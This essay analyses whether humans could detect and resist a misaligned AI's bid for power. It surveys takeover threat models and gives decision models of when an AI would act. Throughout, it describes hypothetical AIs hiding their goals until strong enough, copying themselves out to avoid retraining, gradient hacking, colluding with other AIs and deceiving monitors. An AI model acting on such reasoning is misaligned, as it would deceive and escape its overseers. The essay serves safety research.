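# Would a misaligned AI's bid for power give humans a chance to fight back?

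## What it would take for humans to be able to fight back

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back. A bid for power is an attempt at such a takeover, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, treat takeover as a practical risk, but they disagree about how it would look to people. Some expect that people would see a bid for power under way and could still defeat it. Others expect that by the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to stop it.

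### Why an AI might seek power

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm. With misalignment, the harm comes from the system's own behaviour, even if everyone involved means well.

Small misalignments arise easily. Developers train systems by rewarding them, and the reward can fail to match what the developers wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a system that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick at the moment of release, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. A system can also pursue the wrong goal when it leaves the setting it trained in. An agent that had learned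 to open chests with keys began hoarding the keys and ignoring the chests once keys were plentiful.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals are likely to share them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and it explains why an AI with odd goals might seek power. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both even if it places no value on its own survival. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), identifies the behaviour that matters most as active efforts by an AI to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. An AI that runs an electrical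 grid is misaligned if it runs the grid badly in pursuit of the wrong goal, but it seeks power when it hacks into extra computers to improve its calculations or resists people who try to take control of the grid.

Thorstad thinks the argument proves much less than its users need. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Most people could use the money in a bank, for example, but very few rob one. The claim that an agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is far stronger still, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a milder version of the same doubt, based on current models. His *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes their failures as "bounded". When a model botches a task,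 the failure is connected to the task, and the model does not pretend to work while serving some unrelated aim. Barak does not rule out that such scheming will emerge as models grow more capable.

These objections count against the view that a bid for power is close to inevitable. They don't show that no system will ever make one, and it would take only one. Whether people could defeat an attempt is a separate question.

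### Bostrom's two phases

The usual framing of that question comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book's scenario, as summarised by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, researchers build an AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself, until it does most of the improving and its abilities increase rapidly. The AI then enters a covert preparation phase, in which it settles on a long-term plan, acts friendly and, if necessary, escapes human control. In the overt phase that follows, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody is left to oppose it.

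Bostrom's AI gives up secrecy only once it is strong enough not to need it. So people can see the threat only when resistance is hopeless, not in the earlier phase when resistance might have worked.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about how strong the AI gets before anyone sees it act. Bostrom credits it with "superpowers", meaning skills in areas such as hacking, persuasion and strategy that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Where Bostrom likens the AI's advantage over a person to a person's advantage over a mouse, Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's. If Davis is right, an AI might have to act openly to get the factories, money and allies it lacked, and might have to do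 so while people could still stop it.

### Three conditions

People can fight back only while they have noticed that something is happening, understand that an AI system is the cause, and still have means that work against it. A contestable phase is a period that meets all three conditions.

Noticing an attack helps little if people don't know that an AI is behind it. Barak retells the story of Sable, an imaginary AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. Everyone would notice the virus, but as long as they took it for a natural disease, they would keep strengthening the system that made it. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an event, is notoriously hard with pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post whose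 writers want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, points out that the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and that a pathogen designed with an AI's help might carry no trace of that help.

The most obvious way to fight back is to switch the machines off, which requires knowing where they all are. People could also stop doing the work that AI systems need, such as running power stations and making chips. Forecasts differ on how long AI will need people for this. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of one within twenty years below 10 per cent, and his median guess was fifty years. Even while AI needs people, that dependence may protect humans less than it seems to, since dictators also depend on people who could all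 stop working tomorrow but usually don't.

### Measuring the time that is left

The three conditions can be turned into a rough sum. Count the days from the start of the attempt. Let D be the day on which people recognise it, meaning that they have both noticed it and traced it to an AI. Let R be the response time, the number of days they then need to decide what to do and carry it out. Let N be the point of no return, after which no human response could restore control, whether or not anyone has noticed. The time to spare is

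W = N − (D + R)

Suppose people recognise an attempt on day 11 and need 5 days to respond, so their response takes effect on day 16. If the point of no return is day 30, they have 14 days to spare. If it is day 12, their response comes 4 days too late, even though they recognised the attempt a day before losing control. To contest the attempt in time, they would have had to recognise it before day 7 or respond in less than a day.

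So an attempt is visible in time if D comes before N, but contestable only if D + R also comes before N. Discussions of whether people would "see it coming" often conflate these two conditions. If D comes before N by no more than the response time, R, people see the attempt but can't respond in time to stop it.

W measures only the time available, not the odds of success, and people with fourteen days may still choose a response that fails. The three quantities can also change. An AI that learns it has been discovered might speed up its plans and make N earlier, while people who cut off part of its computing power might make N later. The people responding will not know N. If they cannot tell whether they are in the 30-day case or the 12-day case, they have a reason to act fast, even though this means sometimes acting on a false alarm.

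### Why the point of no return can come early

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to care about is the day when people who want to reduce the danger lose the ability to do much about it. On this view, N could fall years before anything that looks like a takeover, such as the AI controlling the armies or giving the orders.

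He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers who can't be persuaded of the danger in time are about to build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks efforts to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In the last, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously. No AI has attacked anyone in any of these examples. If time is measured from the start of the attempt, N would be negative, and W could not rise above zero however quickly people recognized the attempt and responded.

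The scenario *AI 2027*, as Barak summarises it, applies the same idea to a laboratory. A badly misaligned model called Agent 4 helps build its successor, Agent 5, and secretly makes sure that the new model is even more misaligned. The day Agent 4 succeeds might well be N, and it would look like an ordinary working day to everyone in the building.

Some of Kokotajlo's examples are more final than others. Political opposition can collapse after one bad year, and public debate can recover, so his second and third cases describe a position that is very hard to escape, but not one where restoring control is impossible. He also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, face the same difficulty in their five-level scale for loss of control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), IST researcher Ritika Verma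 explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether the situation can still, in theory, be reversed. This is the right question, but the people who most need the answer would struggle to give it, because saying that nothing can be done is a claim about every possible response, including those nobody has thought of.

### Four patterns

A bid for power could take one of four broad forms, depending on D, R and N. These forms are only illustrations, and the arguments for expecting one over another are a separate matter.

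A decisive strike is a bid for power that an AI prepares in secret and has already won by the time humans notice it. For example, an AI might appear to behave well for a year while planting backdoors in power grids and military networks. When it acted, generals would be unable to get orders to anyone.

In a quiet capture, control passes to AI systems without any visible attack. Ministries and companies hand over one decision after another because the systems decide faster and better, and the systems slightly bias each decision towards keeping their own authority. When a new government tries to take the decisions back, nobody still knows how to make them. A quiet capture has no obvious day zero, and D may never come.

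An AI's attempt to take power is premature if the AI is not yet strong enough to be likely to win. For example, a model might find out that its developer will retrain it next week and copy itself to rented servers, with no real plan for what to do there. Engineers might then notice the bill and delete the copies two days later. Acting this early may still be reasonable. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that an AI still in training may never get another chance, because the training could change it first.

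In an open struggle, people recognise the AI's bid for power and resist it while the outcome is still undecided. For example, a group of AI systems might seize several data centres and win the protection of one national government, and everybody would know who was behind it. Each side would have power stations, factories and weapons, and for months neither could defeat the other.

Premature attempts, open struggles and decisive strikes can overlap. A premature attempt that engineers fail to stop in the first week could grow into an open struggle, and an open struggle may also include a decisive strike that failed.

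### Warning shots

People who expect humanity to get a chance to fight back often predict a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but could lead people to act against a larger danger. A warning shot differs from a contestable phase, which is the part of a bid for power during which people can defeat it. A warning shot comes before the larger danger and need not involve a bid for power at all. For example, it could be a terrorist building a weapon with an AI's help.

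A contestable phase and a warning shot also have different requirements. During a contestable phase, people have to be right about the cause, or they will aim at the wrong target. For a warning shot, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, people only have to believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was. But the event must also be sudden and surprising, happen early enough to matter, and turn people against further AI development, and a workable policy must already be available. Public alarm depends more on how an event feels than on how dangerous it was. The same post contrasts the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with the 2015 hacking of Ukraine's power grid. The Colonial attackers never touched the pipeline's controls, yet drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. The Ukrainian attack cut off electricity to about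 230,000 people for a few hours, and few outside the security profession remember it.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines AI companies responding to an AI-assisted plague by asking to move faster, so that they can build a better AI to defend against plagues. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. It argues that clumsy or partial bids for power have become more plausible, since today's models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others and may overestimate their abilities, and that people could decide in advance how to respond. A premature bid that fails might then give people more time, both because they beat it and because they would recognise the next one sooner and respond to it faster.

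### What evidence there is to go on

No AI system has ever carried out a successful bid for power, so no case provides all three numbers. Each kind of evidence helps with part of the calculation. Arguments can show which assumptions would put N before D. Researchers can use formal models to calculate when an AI that weighs its chances would choose to act, and so how strong it would be when people first saw it. The history of surprise attacks helps in estimating D and R because it records how long states with professional intelligence services took to believe a warning and act on it. Coups are the nearest thing to a record of N, since historians can often name the hour after which a government could no longer save itself, although the plotters were people who needed other people to obey them. Records of cyber campaigns provide measured values of D, since they show how many weeks or months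 an intruder spent in a network before anyone noticed. Experiments on AI models test whether they hide what they are doing and whether they act together, both of which would delay recognition. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted without permission, provide real figures for D and R, but those systems were too weak to bring N close.

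## The arguments for a decisive move, a quiet one and an open struggle

People who expect a sudden defeat and people who expect a long fight usually agree that a misaligned AI might seek power. They disagree about how strong it would be when it first gave itself away, and about whether it would do better to attack, wait or trade. The answers to these two questions largely determine whether D, the day people recognise an attempt, comes early enough before N, the point of no return.

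### The treacherous turn

The AI in Bostrom's scenario acts friendly until it is strong enough to drop the pretence. He called that moment the treacherous turn, and the case for a decisive strike depends on it:

1. While an AI is weak, humans who catch it misbehaving can retrain it or switch it off.
2. An AI that understands this, and has goals humans would reject, will behave well while it is weak.
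3. It can tell when it has become strong enough to win.
4. So it will make its first open move only when it is strong enough to win, and humans will recognise the attempt too late.

The third premise is easy to overlook. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant separated three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether one could take over the world. All three could improve smoothly, and the first attempt would still succeed as long as the second and third skills came early. Similarly, support for a mutiny can grow gradually without the ship's captain noticing, because the mutineers keep quiet until enough of them have joined. An AI that was good at plotting but poor at judging its own strength would move too soon.

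Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument most starkly. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, using "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. Nor do they expect weaker systems to raise a clear alarm. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, they argue, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. They also expect people to get used to each step, so that an escape attempt slightly more competent than the last would cause little alarm.

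An obvious objection is that this argument concerns AIs far above human ability, and weaker ones will come first. The argument applies to weaker AIs only if they can also hide their goals and judge their chances of success, and an AI may try to deceive people and do it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection, since they expect any disaster that serves as a warning to come from a much less capable AI. They still argue that people would fail to learn from it. That claim is about humans, so it needs different evidence.

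Yudkowsky and Soares give mixed evidence on how well institutions learn from disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable cause, changed the spacecraft, and later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. American aviation regulators investigate every crash and keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. So institutions can learn from disasters when they understand the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a worse position, because they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare and never find out what went wrong inside it.

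Retraining of that kind could even produce the treacherous turn. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) imagines an AI that wrecks a server and gets a low score for it. The AI might learn to leave servers alone, or it might learn to make sure that no human ever finds out and marks it down. Both policies avoid the low score, and Christiano says it is very unclear which one training would produce. If it is the second, every small misdeed that people catch and correct pushes the AI towards attempting only large ones. He also thinks that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly in advance, which would warn researchers even if the public got no warning.

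### Handing over work that nobody can check

Christiano does not think a single scheming AI that takes its creators by surprise is what failure will probably look like. His best-known alternative, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), supports a quiet capture:

1. AI systems make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than the things those measures stand for.
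2. Countries that refuse to hand work over to such systems fall behind those that do.
3. As the systems multiply, humans can no longer check the work, so they rely on other AI systems to check it.
4. Some systems will seek influence for its own sake, and tests will struggle to remove them, because seeming trustworthy is a good way to gain influence.
5. So humans lose control by degrees, until they could not recover if many systems failed at once.

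Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce complaints about the police and make residents feel safer. The AI can do both by hiding police failures and discouraging people from complaining. In the same scenario, investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a while, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

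Christiano describes two endings. In the loud one, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction. The disturbance pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for, and they fail too. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what is left than from continuing to cooperate. In the bloodless ending, generals give an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem.

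N has already passed by the time of the loud ending, though the visible destruction and people's attempts to stop it could easily make that ending pass for an open struggle. N fell on whatever day society became too dependent on these systems to survive if they all failed together, and nobody would have had a reason to note that day. A "quiet" move can also involve force. A reader of the essay objected that its tone could mislead people about this, since any army worth having would by then be robotic.

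In his 2023 talk, Christiano explains why many AI systems might fail together by comparing the situation to a revolt or a coup. Each AI behaves as long as it expects the others to stop it, but if each expects the others to join in, joining becomes the better choice, and the AIs that were supposed to keep watch join too. A war could cause this shift, as could a cascade in which a few systems misbehave, humans visibly lose control, and more systems conclude that it is time to join. He presents this outcome as plausible, with a probability in the tens of per cent, but not very likely.

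But a cascade and the events leading up to it take time, so institutions, rivals and partial failures could expose the problem early. Christiano expects that people will cope for a while by noticing bad measures and replacing them. He also expects occasional spectacular failures, such as an automated company that disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. Such failures would be front-page news, and competitors would have good reason to publicise them.

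He answers that precautions on the necessary scale would be expensive, so governments may not pay for them without a clear warning, and that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. People have many chances to notice a gradual loss of control, but no deadline forces them to act. Governments' handling of other slow problems supports his view. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that COVID-19 gave governments an excellent reason to ban the riskiest virus research, whether or not a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, and that the research largely continued.

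The third premise may be the weakest, because people could still build checks that don't share the faults of the systems they check. Dung and Mai (2025) make the general point that layered safety, in which developers combine several imperfect protections in the hope that at least one will hold, works only to the extent that the layers fail under different conditions. Using an AI to monitor a copy of itself may therefore add almost no protection.

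### A contest of numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He sets aside whether they would want to, and asks what would happen if they did and worked together:

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it.
2. So whoever trains the first AI with human-level skills can run an enormous number of copies.
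3. A population of that size could earn money, recruit human allies and build weapons.
4. So it could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and out-producing them.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. He also assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and says that a later date would raise the numbers, so an earlier one should lower them.

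Human-level AIs could not count on secretly inventing an unbeatable weapon. They would have to accumulate servers, factories, robots and money, and people could compete with them for all of these. This is the main reason to expect an open struggle, but the build-up might not look like a struggle. Humans could destroy the few places that hold most of the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for a safe base before they openly turn against humans. Human allies could rent one under their own names, or the AIs could fake the records on a company's servers to appear to be working hard for it. By the time the base looked hostile, it might be so well armed that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares them to the signs before a civil war, when people start fighting very quickly once they see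 a chance to win.

So his argument is compatible with either a long struggle or a short one that humans enter late. Several facts about the AIs would affect which of these happened.

One factor is how long the AIs would need human labour. If they killed or disabled most people before they could do without it, they would destroy their own supply chain. Until then they would need human collaborators, any of whom might reveal what they were doing.

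It would also help humans if the AI's abilities were uneven. A plan that requires the AI both to break into computers and to run a factory can fail at the factory after the break-in has exposed the AI.

Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among rival AIs would protect humans, because the AIs' total strength is what matters if they prefer to cooperate with each other. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks they would not all side with each other. Wealth and power among people, companies and countries are usually spread so that no single holder has more than 80 per cent, and he expects the same of AIs. If a war came, he would expect humans and AIs to fight on both sides. Humans would then have strong allies but perhaps little say in the outcome, just as some animals have occasionally benefited from human wars without gaining any control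 over what happened next.

### Would fighting be worth it?

Barnett has a more basic objection, which applies to strikes and struggles alike:

1. Violence wastes resources and can fail, and everyone whose plans it threatens will resist, including other AIs.
2. An AI can get much of what it wants lawfully, by selling its work and buying what it needs.
3. The weaker humans become, the less an AI gains by getting rid of them.
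4. So even an AI that could take over the world might do better not to.

Barnett adds that the usual argument for takeover would also apply to humans. If powerful agents always attacked those with different values, history would contain far more attempts at conquest than it does. His own values differ at least somewhat from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. In one outline of the argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent.

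The best answer comes from research on why humans go to war even though war is wasteful. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model to AIs and humans. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sides are dividing 100 units of resources, the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If both believe the AIs have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the AIs expect 60 units from a war and the humans expect 20. Any division that gives the AIs between 60 and 80 units is then better for both sides than fighting.

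Now suppose they disagree about the odds. The AIs believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and won't accept less than 80. The humans believe the chances are even and expect 40 from a war, so they won't give up more than 60, and no division satisfies both sides. The paper argues that such disagreements are especially likely here because AI capabilities are hard to measure and neither side has fought a war like this before.

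Shifts in power cause a different problem. Both sides may agree that the odds are even today, but the humans may expect the AIs to have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The AIs could then demand at least 80, whatever they had promised, and the humans would keep 20 at most. Fighting now would be worth 40 to the humans, so they might start the war, which would probably be open. It could also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own.

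All of this assumes that the two sides know about each other. A misaligned AI that is still hiding its goals cannot offer a deal without revealing them, and its developer might then retrain it. Barnett's peaceful route is therefore much easier for AIs that already have some legal standing, and he suggests giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. Critics have also objected that the losses from a war on Earth may be trivial compared with what a winner could go on to build, and that AIs whose advantage was likely to be temporary would have reason to use it quickly.

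Even if Barnett is right, humans might not keep control. He acknowledges that his argument does not address a lawful, peaceful takeover, which he does not think would be very bad in itself. If AIs bought up most of the economy and people could never reverse it, humans would have lost control without any violence.

### What would make a bid rational

These arguments make different assumptions about what an AI stands to gain and lose. In a later essay, Carlsmith separates five considerations: how likely the AI is to succeed, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, how bad failure would be for it, and how good its best permitted alternative is.

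His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with roughly even odds of getting 10 million dollars. To keep the money, she would have to abandon her life and flee abroad. She may also dislike lying and stealing, dread prison, and be fairly happy in her job. So the fact that the money would be useful to her isn't enough to show that she would try to steal it.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments seem simple because they assume an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI need not worry about failure, and if it has some aversion to lying or killing, it can probably find a route that avoids them. It only has to want the result slightly more than its best alternative. If takeover is harder, the risk of failure, the AI's aversions and the appeal of its alternatives all start to matter.

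Suppose an AI that manages a bank's servers needs more computing power for a project of its own. If it is nearly certain to win, it has no reason to reveal its plans before it acts. If its chances are even and failure means deletion, it may do nothing, or it may wait and gather strength, and the two would look the same from the outside. A reliable legal way to earn computing power might be enough for years. If many AIs took that path and people came to depend on them, the result could be a quiet capture of power. But if the bank plans to replace the AI on Friday, the AI has almost nothing to lose and may act even with a 5 per cent chance of success. The bank's engineers would probably notice such a premature attempt.

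The number of escape routes also matters. If the model has a hundred, it can choose one that violates none of its inhibitions, and the engineers cannot guard them all as they could if they knew which one to watch. If it also needs help from AIs at other companies, it has to persuade them, and any of them could report it. If enough of them agree while others stay loyal, the result could be an open struggle with AIs on both sides.

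A good peaceful alternative therefore makes a bid for power less likely. But it most discourages weak and desperate AIs, whose bids people could most easily defeat and learn from.

Thorstad questions whether AIs would want power enough to seize it. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh that loss. He finds no good argument that developers will build such a system. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible reasons. The refusal is decent evidence that language models don't misread instructions in the crude way that older thought experiments imagined, but weak evidence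 about hidden goals in a more capable system, since an AI concealing its goals until it could act on them would give the same answer.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but far from obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have an easy victory available if progress is extremely fast. Somewhat weaker AIs would already have changed the world before it arrived. Some would have strengthened its developer's security, and others would be working for competitors close behind. But this protection comes mostly from other powerful AIs. People who rely on it no longer have to trust a single system, but they have to trust that the others won't join it or stop taking instructions, each for its own reasons.

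### Would similar AIs defect together?

In the GPT-3 era, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued about this. Hubinger expected the AIs in use at any one time to be similar. Training would be so expensive that most organisations would license the leading system, and those that built their own would copy a method that had already worked. Each generation would also help to build the next. So he thought that either all the AIs would be aligned, to about the same degree, or none would be.

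If none were, he saw little chance of a warning. An AI that suspects a rival will act first, or expects a successor with different goals, has a reason to move early. If its rivals and successors all want what it wants, it can wait, and the AIs can act together at the best moment. That would make D later, because no system would expose the others by acting alone. It could also make N earlier, because AIs too weak to win alone could win together.

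Shah doubted several of the steps. Developers adapt AIs to different tasks with different data, and he expected that to affect their alignment. Hubinger replied that such adaptation mostly directs a general system towards a task it can already do, without changing its underlying aims. Shah also observed that people are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Two identical systems could conflict if each wanted power for itself. Carlsmith compares such systems to clones of a psychopathic egoist.

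Shah also did not think that similarity among AI systems would remove most kinds of warning. An incompetent deceiver can get caught no matter how many copies of it exist, and researchers can expose one in the laboratory. Hubinger answered that developers would catch incompetent deceivers during training and not release them. Shah counted that as a warning, but Hubinger used "warning shot" to mean obvious harm in the real world from a system already in use.

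Much of their disagreement came down to that definition, and Shah eventually estimated the probability of different kinds of event. He assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly, and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs capable of each kind of harm were doing a significant share of the world's work. He gave a 95 per cent chance to minor deceptions that damage trust, such as an assistant pretending not to know how to use a scheduling tool, and 90 per cent to acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzling from a company. He gave 60 per cent to harm serious enough to be huge news, and 20 per cent to an AI trying and failing to take over the world.

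Shah thought a failed takeover attempt unlikely, but he was still the more optimistic of the two about warnings because he expected lesser incidents to persuade experts, and experts to persuade politicians. The participant who had brought up the mutiny thought small incidents would make people only moderately more cautious.

Similarity among the AIs could also help the defenders, though neither side of the exchange made much of this. If all the AIs share one hidden goal, proving that one copy has it would give people strong grounds to suspect the rest. Even if they found out late, they would be alerted to every system at once. That would help little if R, the time people need to respond, included replacing every AI they depended on.

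### The facts in dispute

Those who expect a decisive strike think AIs will learn to hide their aims and judge their strength before they can win, so the first serious attempt may well succeed. Those who expect a struggle think AIs will try to take power before they have those skills, so people should see failed attempts first. The two camps also disagree about whether training against the misbehaviour developers catch removes the motive or only teaches the AI to be more careful.

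Writers also disagree about how far ahead of everything else the strongest AI would be when it could first act. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be so far ahead that resistance would be pointless. Barnett expects many competitors of comparable strength, but Karnofsky thinks competitors would not help humans if they preferred to side with one another. Who is right depends partly on whether AIs trained by the same few methods share faults, and whether shared faults are enough to make them allies.

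Christiano's scenario depends less on any AI's plans than on how fast people hand over work and whether they can still check that work by means the AIs don't control. How long AIs need human labour matters to everyone's forecast, because while they need it, defeating humans would also threaten the AIs' electricity supply. Barnett's hopes depend on how much an AI with unwelcome goals could get lawfully, compared with what it could take. Economists may be better placed than AI researchers to answer that question.

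## Models of when an AI would act

An AI that bids for power with a 20 per cent chance of winning will probably lose, and people may learn from its failure. If it waits until it is almost certain to win, people can do very little to fight back. Mathematical models can show what would push an AI towards acting early or waiting. Nobody has measured most of their inputs, so their numbers are only illustrative, but the models are useful for showing how changing an assumption changes the result.

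### Waiting against being replaced

A misaligned AI that hides its goals may grow stronger by waiting, but retraining could change those goals first. *Can the AI afford to wait* adds that the AI's developers may also drop it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, because a better model has come out or the board has fired the chief executive. According to the post, the AI would probably weigh this "goal decay" against how fast its chances of taking power improve, which would imply a best time to act.

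The same trade-off fits in a small model. Suppose that an AI which acts after t years succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−kt)

where e is the constant 2.718 and k sets how fast the AI's chances grow. If k is 0.5, the chance of success is 39 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after two, and it creeps towards certainty after that. Let h be the yearly rate at which developers retrain or retire such an AI. The chance that it is still running after t years, with its goals intact, is e^(−ht). If h is 0.1, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, and if h is 2, it has a 14 per cent chance.

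To win, the AI has to last until it acts and then succeed. The probability of both is

(1 − e^(−kt)) × e^(−ht)

The best moment is where this stops rising, so the derivative with respect to t is zero:

k e^(−kt) e^(−ht) − h (1 − e^(−kt)) e^(−ht) = 0

Dividing by e^(−ht) leaves k e^(−kt) = h (1 − e^(−kt)), which gives e^(−kt) = h/(k + h). The AI's chance of success at the moment it acts is therefore

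1 − h/(k + h) = k/(k + h)

It reaches that point after (1/k) × ln(1 + k/h) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With k fixed at 0.5, three illustrative values of h give very different outcomes.

| Replacement rate h | AI acts after | Chance of success when it acts | Developers replace it first | It acts and fails | It acts and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 83% | 30% | 12% | 58% |
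| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 months | 20% | 59% | 33% | 8% |

An AI that expects to last for years makes few failed bids for power. One that expects to last for months fails in four of every five bids, so people are much more likely to get a chance to fight back against it.

But people may not notice a failed attempt. Suppose an AI tries to copy itself to an outside server and uses the wrong password. The failed login might go unread in the log, or an engineer might read the entry and blame a bug. If people recognise only half of the failed attempts as bids for power, the 33 per cent in the last row falls to 16. A hurried AI also has a reason to prefer plans whose failures look like accidents, since it may then get to try again.

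In this model, replacement counts as a loss for the AI only if its successor has a different goal, because a successor with the same goal could carry on the work. If developers replace models at a rate h and the successor shares the AI's goal with probability s, the effective replacement rate is h × (1 − s). With h at 2 and s at 95 per cent, the effective rate is 0.1, and the AI waits for an 83 per cent chance of success instead of acting at 20 per cent. If successive generations of AI are similar, as Hubinger expected, they would therefore wait for better odds before acting.

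The post considers whether an AI could also keep its own goal through training. Once an AI performs well in training whatever its goal is, training no longer pushes against that goal, but the goal could still drift as a side effect. The AI might try to prevent this by steering its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. The post cites work arguing that this is extremely difficult. The order in which the AI gains these abilities matters, because an AI that learns to protect its goal before it is strong enough to have a chance of winning has no reason to act early for fear that training will change the goal.

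The result k/(k + h) also depends on the shape of the curve, and the curve above favors humans. In general, the AI should act once the proportional growth in its chance of success has fallen to h. On that curve, proportional growth is fastest at the start, so it falls to h fairly soon. Suppose instead that the AI's chance of success stays tiny for a while and then doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Even if developers replace the AI about once a year (h = 1), it should keep waiting until the doubling stops, when success may be close to certain. Rapid late growth can therefore produce what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, even with frequent replacement.

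The model leaves out any dislike the AI has of what a bid for power would involve, and any acceptable life it could lead without one. Both appear in Carlsmith's list of considerations, and both would make the AI wait longer or never act. The model also assumes that the AI calculates correctly. One commenter on the post expected some systems to break out early and others to wait, whether or not it made sense for them, but another thought that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be behaving quite rationally by then.

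### The overconfident first mover

If AIs differ in when they would act, the first attempt comes from whichever AI moves earliest, so the average AI is the wrong one to study. The blogger titotal (2024) makes this argument with a simulation in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning the attack.

In the simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs plot separately. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80 per cent chance of victory, and attacks after that long. The correct answer is 10 years. The guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them lie between 8 and 12. But the AI with the lowest guess attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, and the first attack did not come close to 10 years in any run. With ten AIs instead of a thousand, the first attack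 most likely comes at about 7.5 years, and the first attacker is still almost never ready.

The first attack has a decent chance of coming on time only when there are three AIs. Each AI has an even chance of guessing 10 or more, so the chance that all three do is one in eight. titotal thought the first attack was just as likely to come at least four years early, but under the assumed distribution the chance of that is about 7 per cent.

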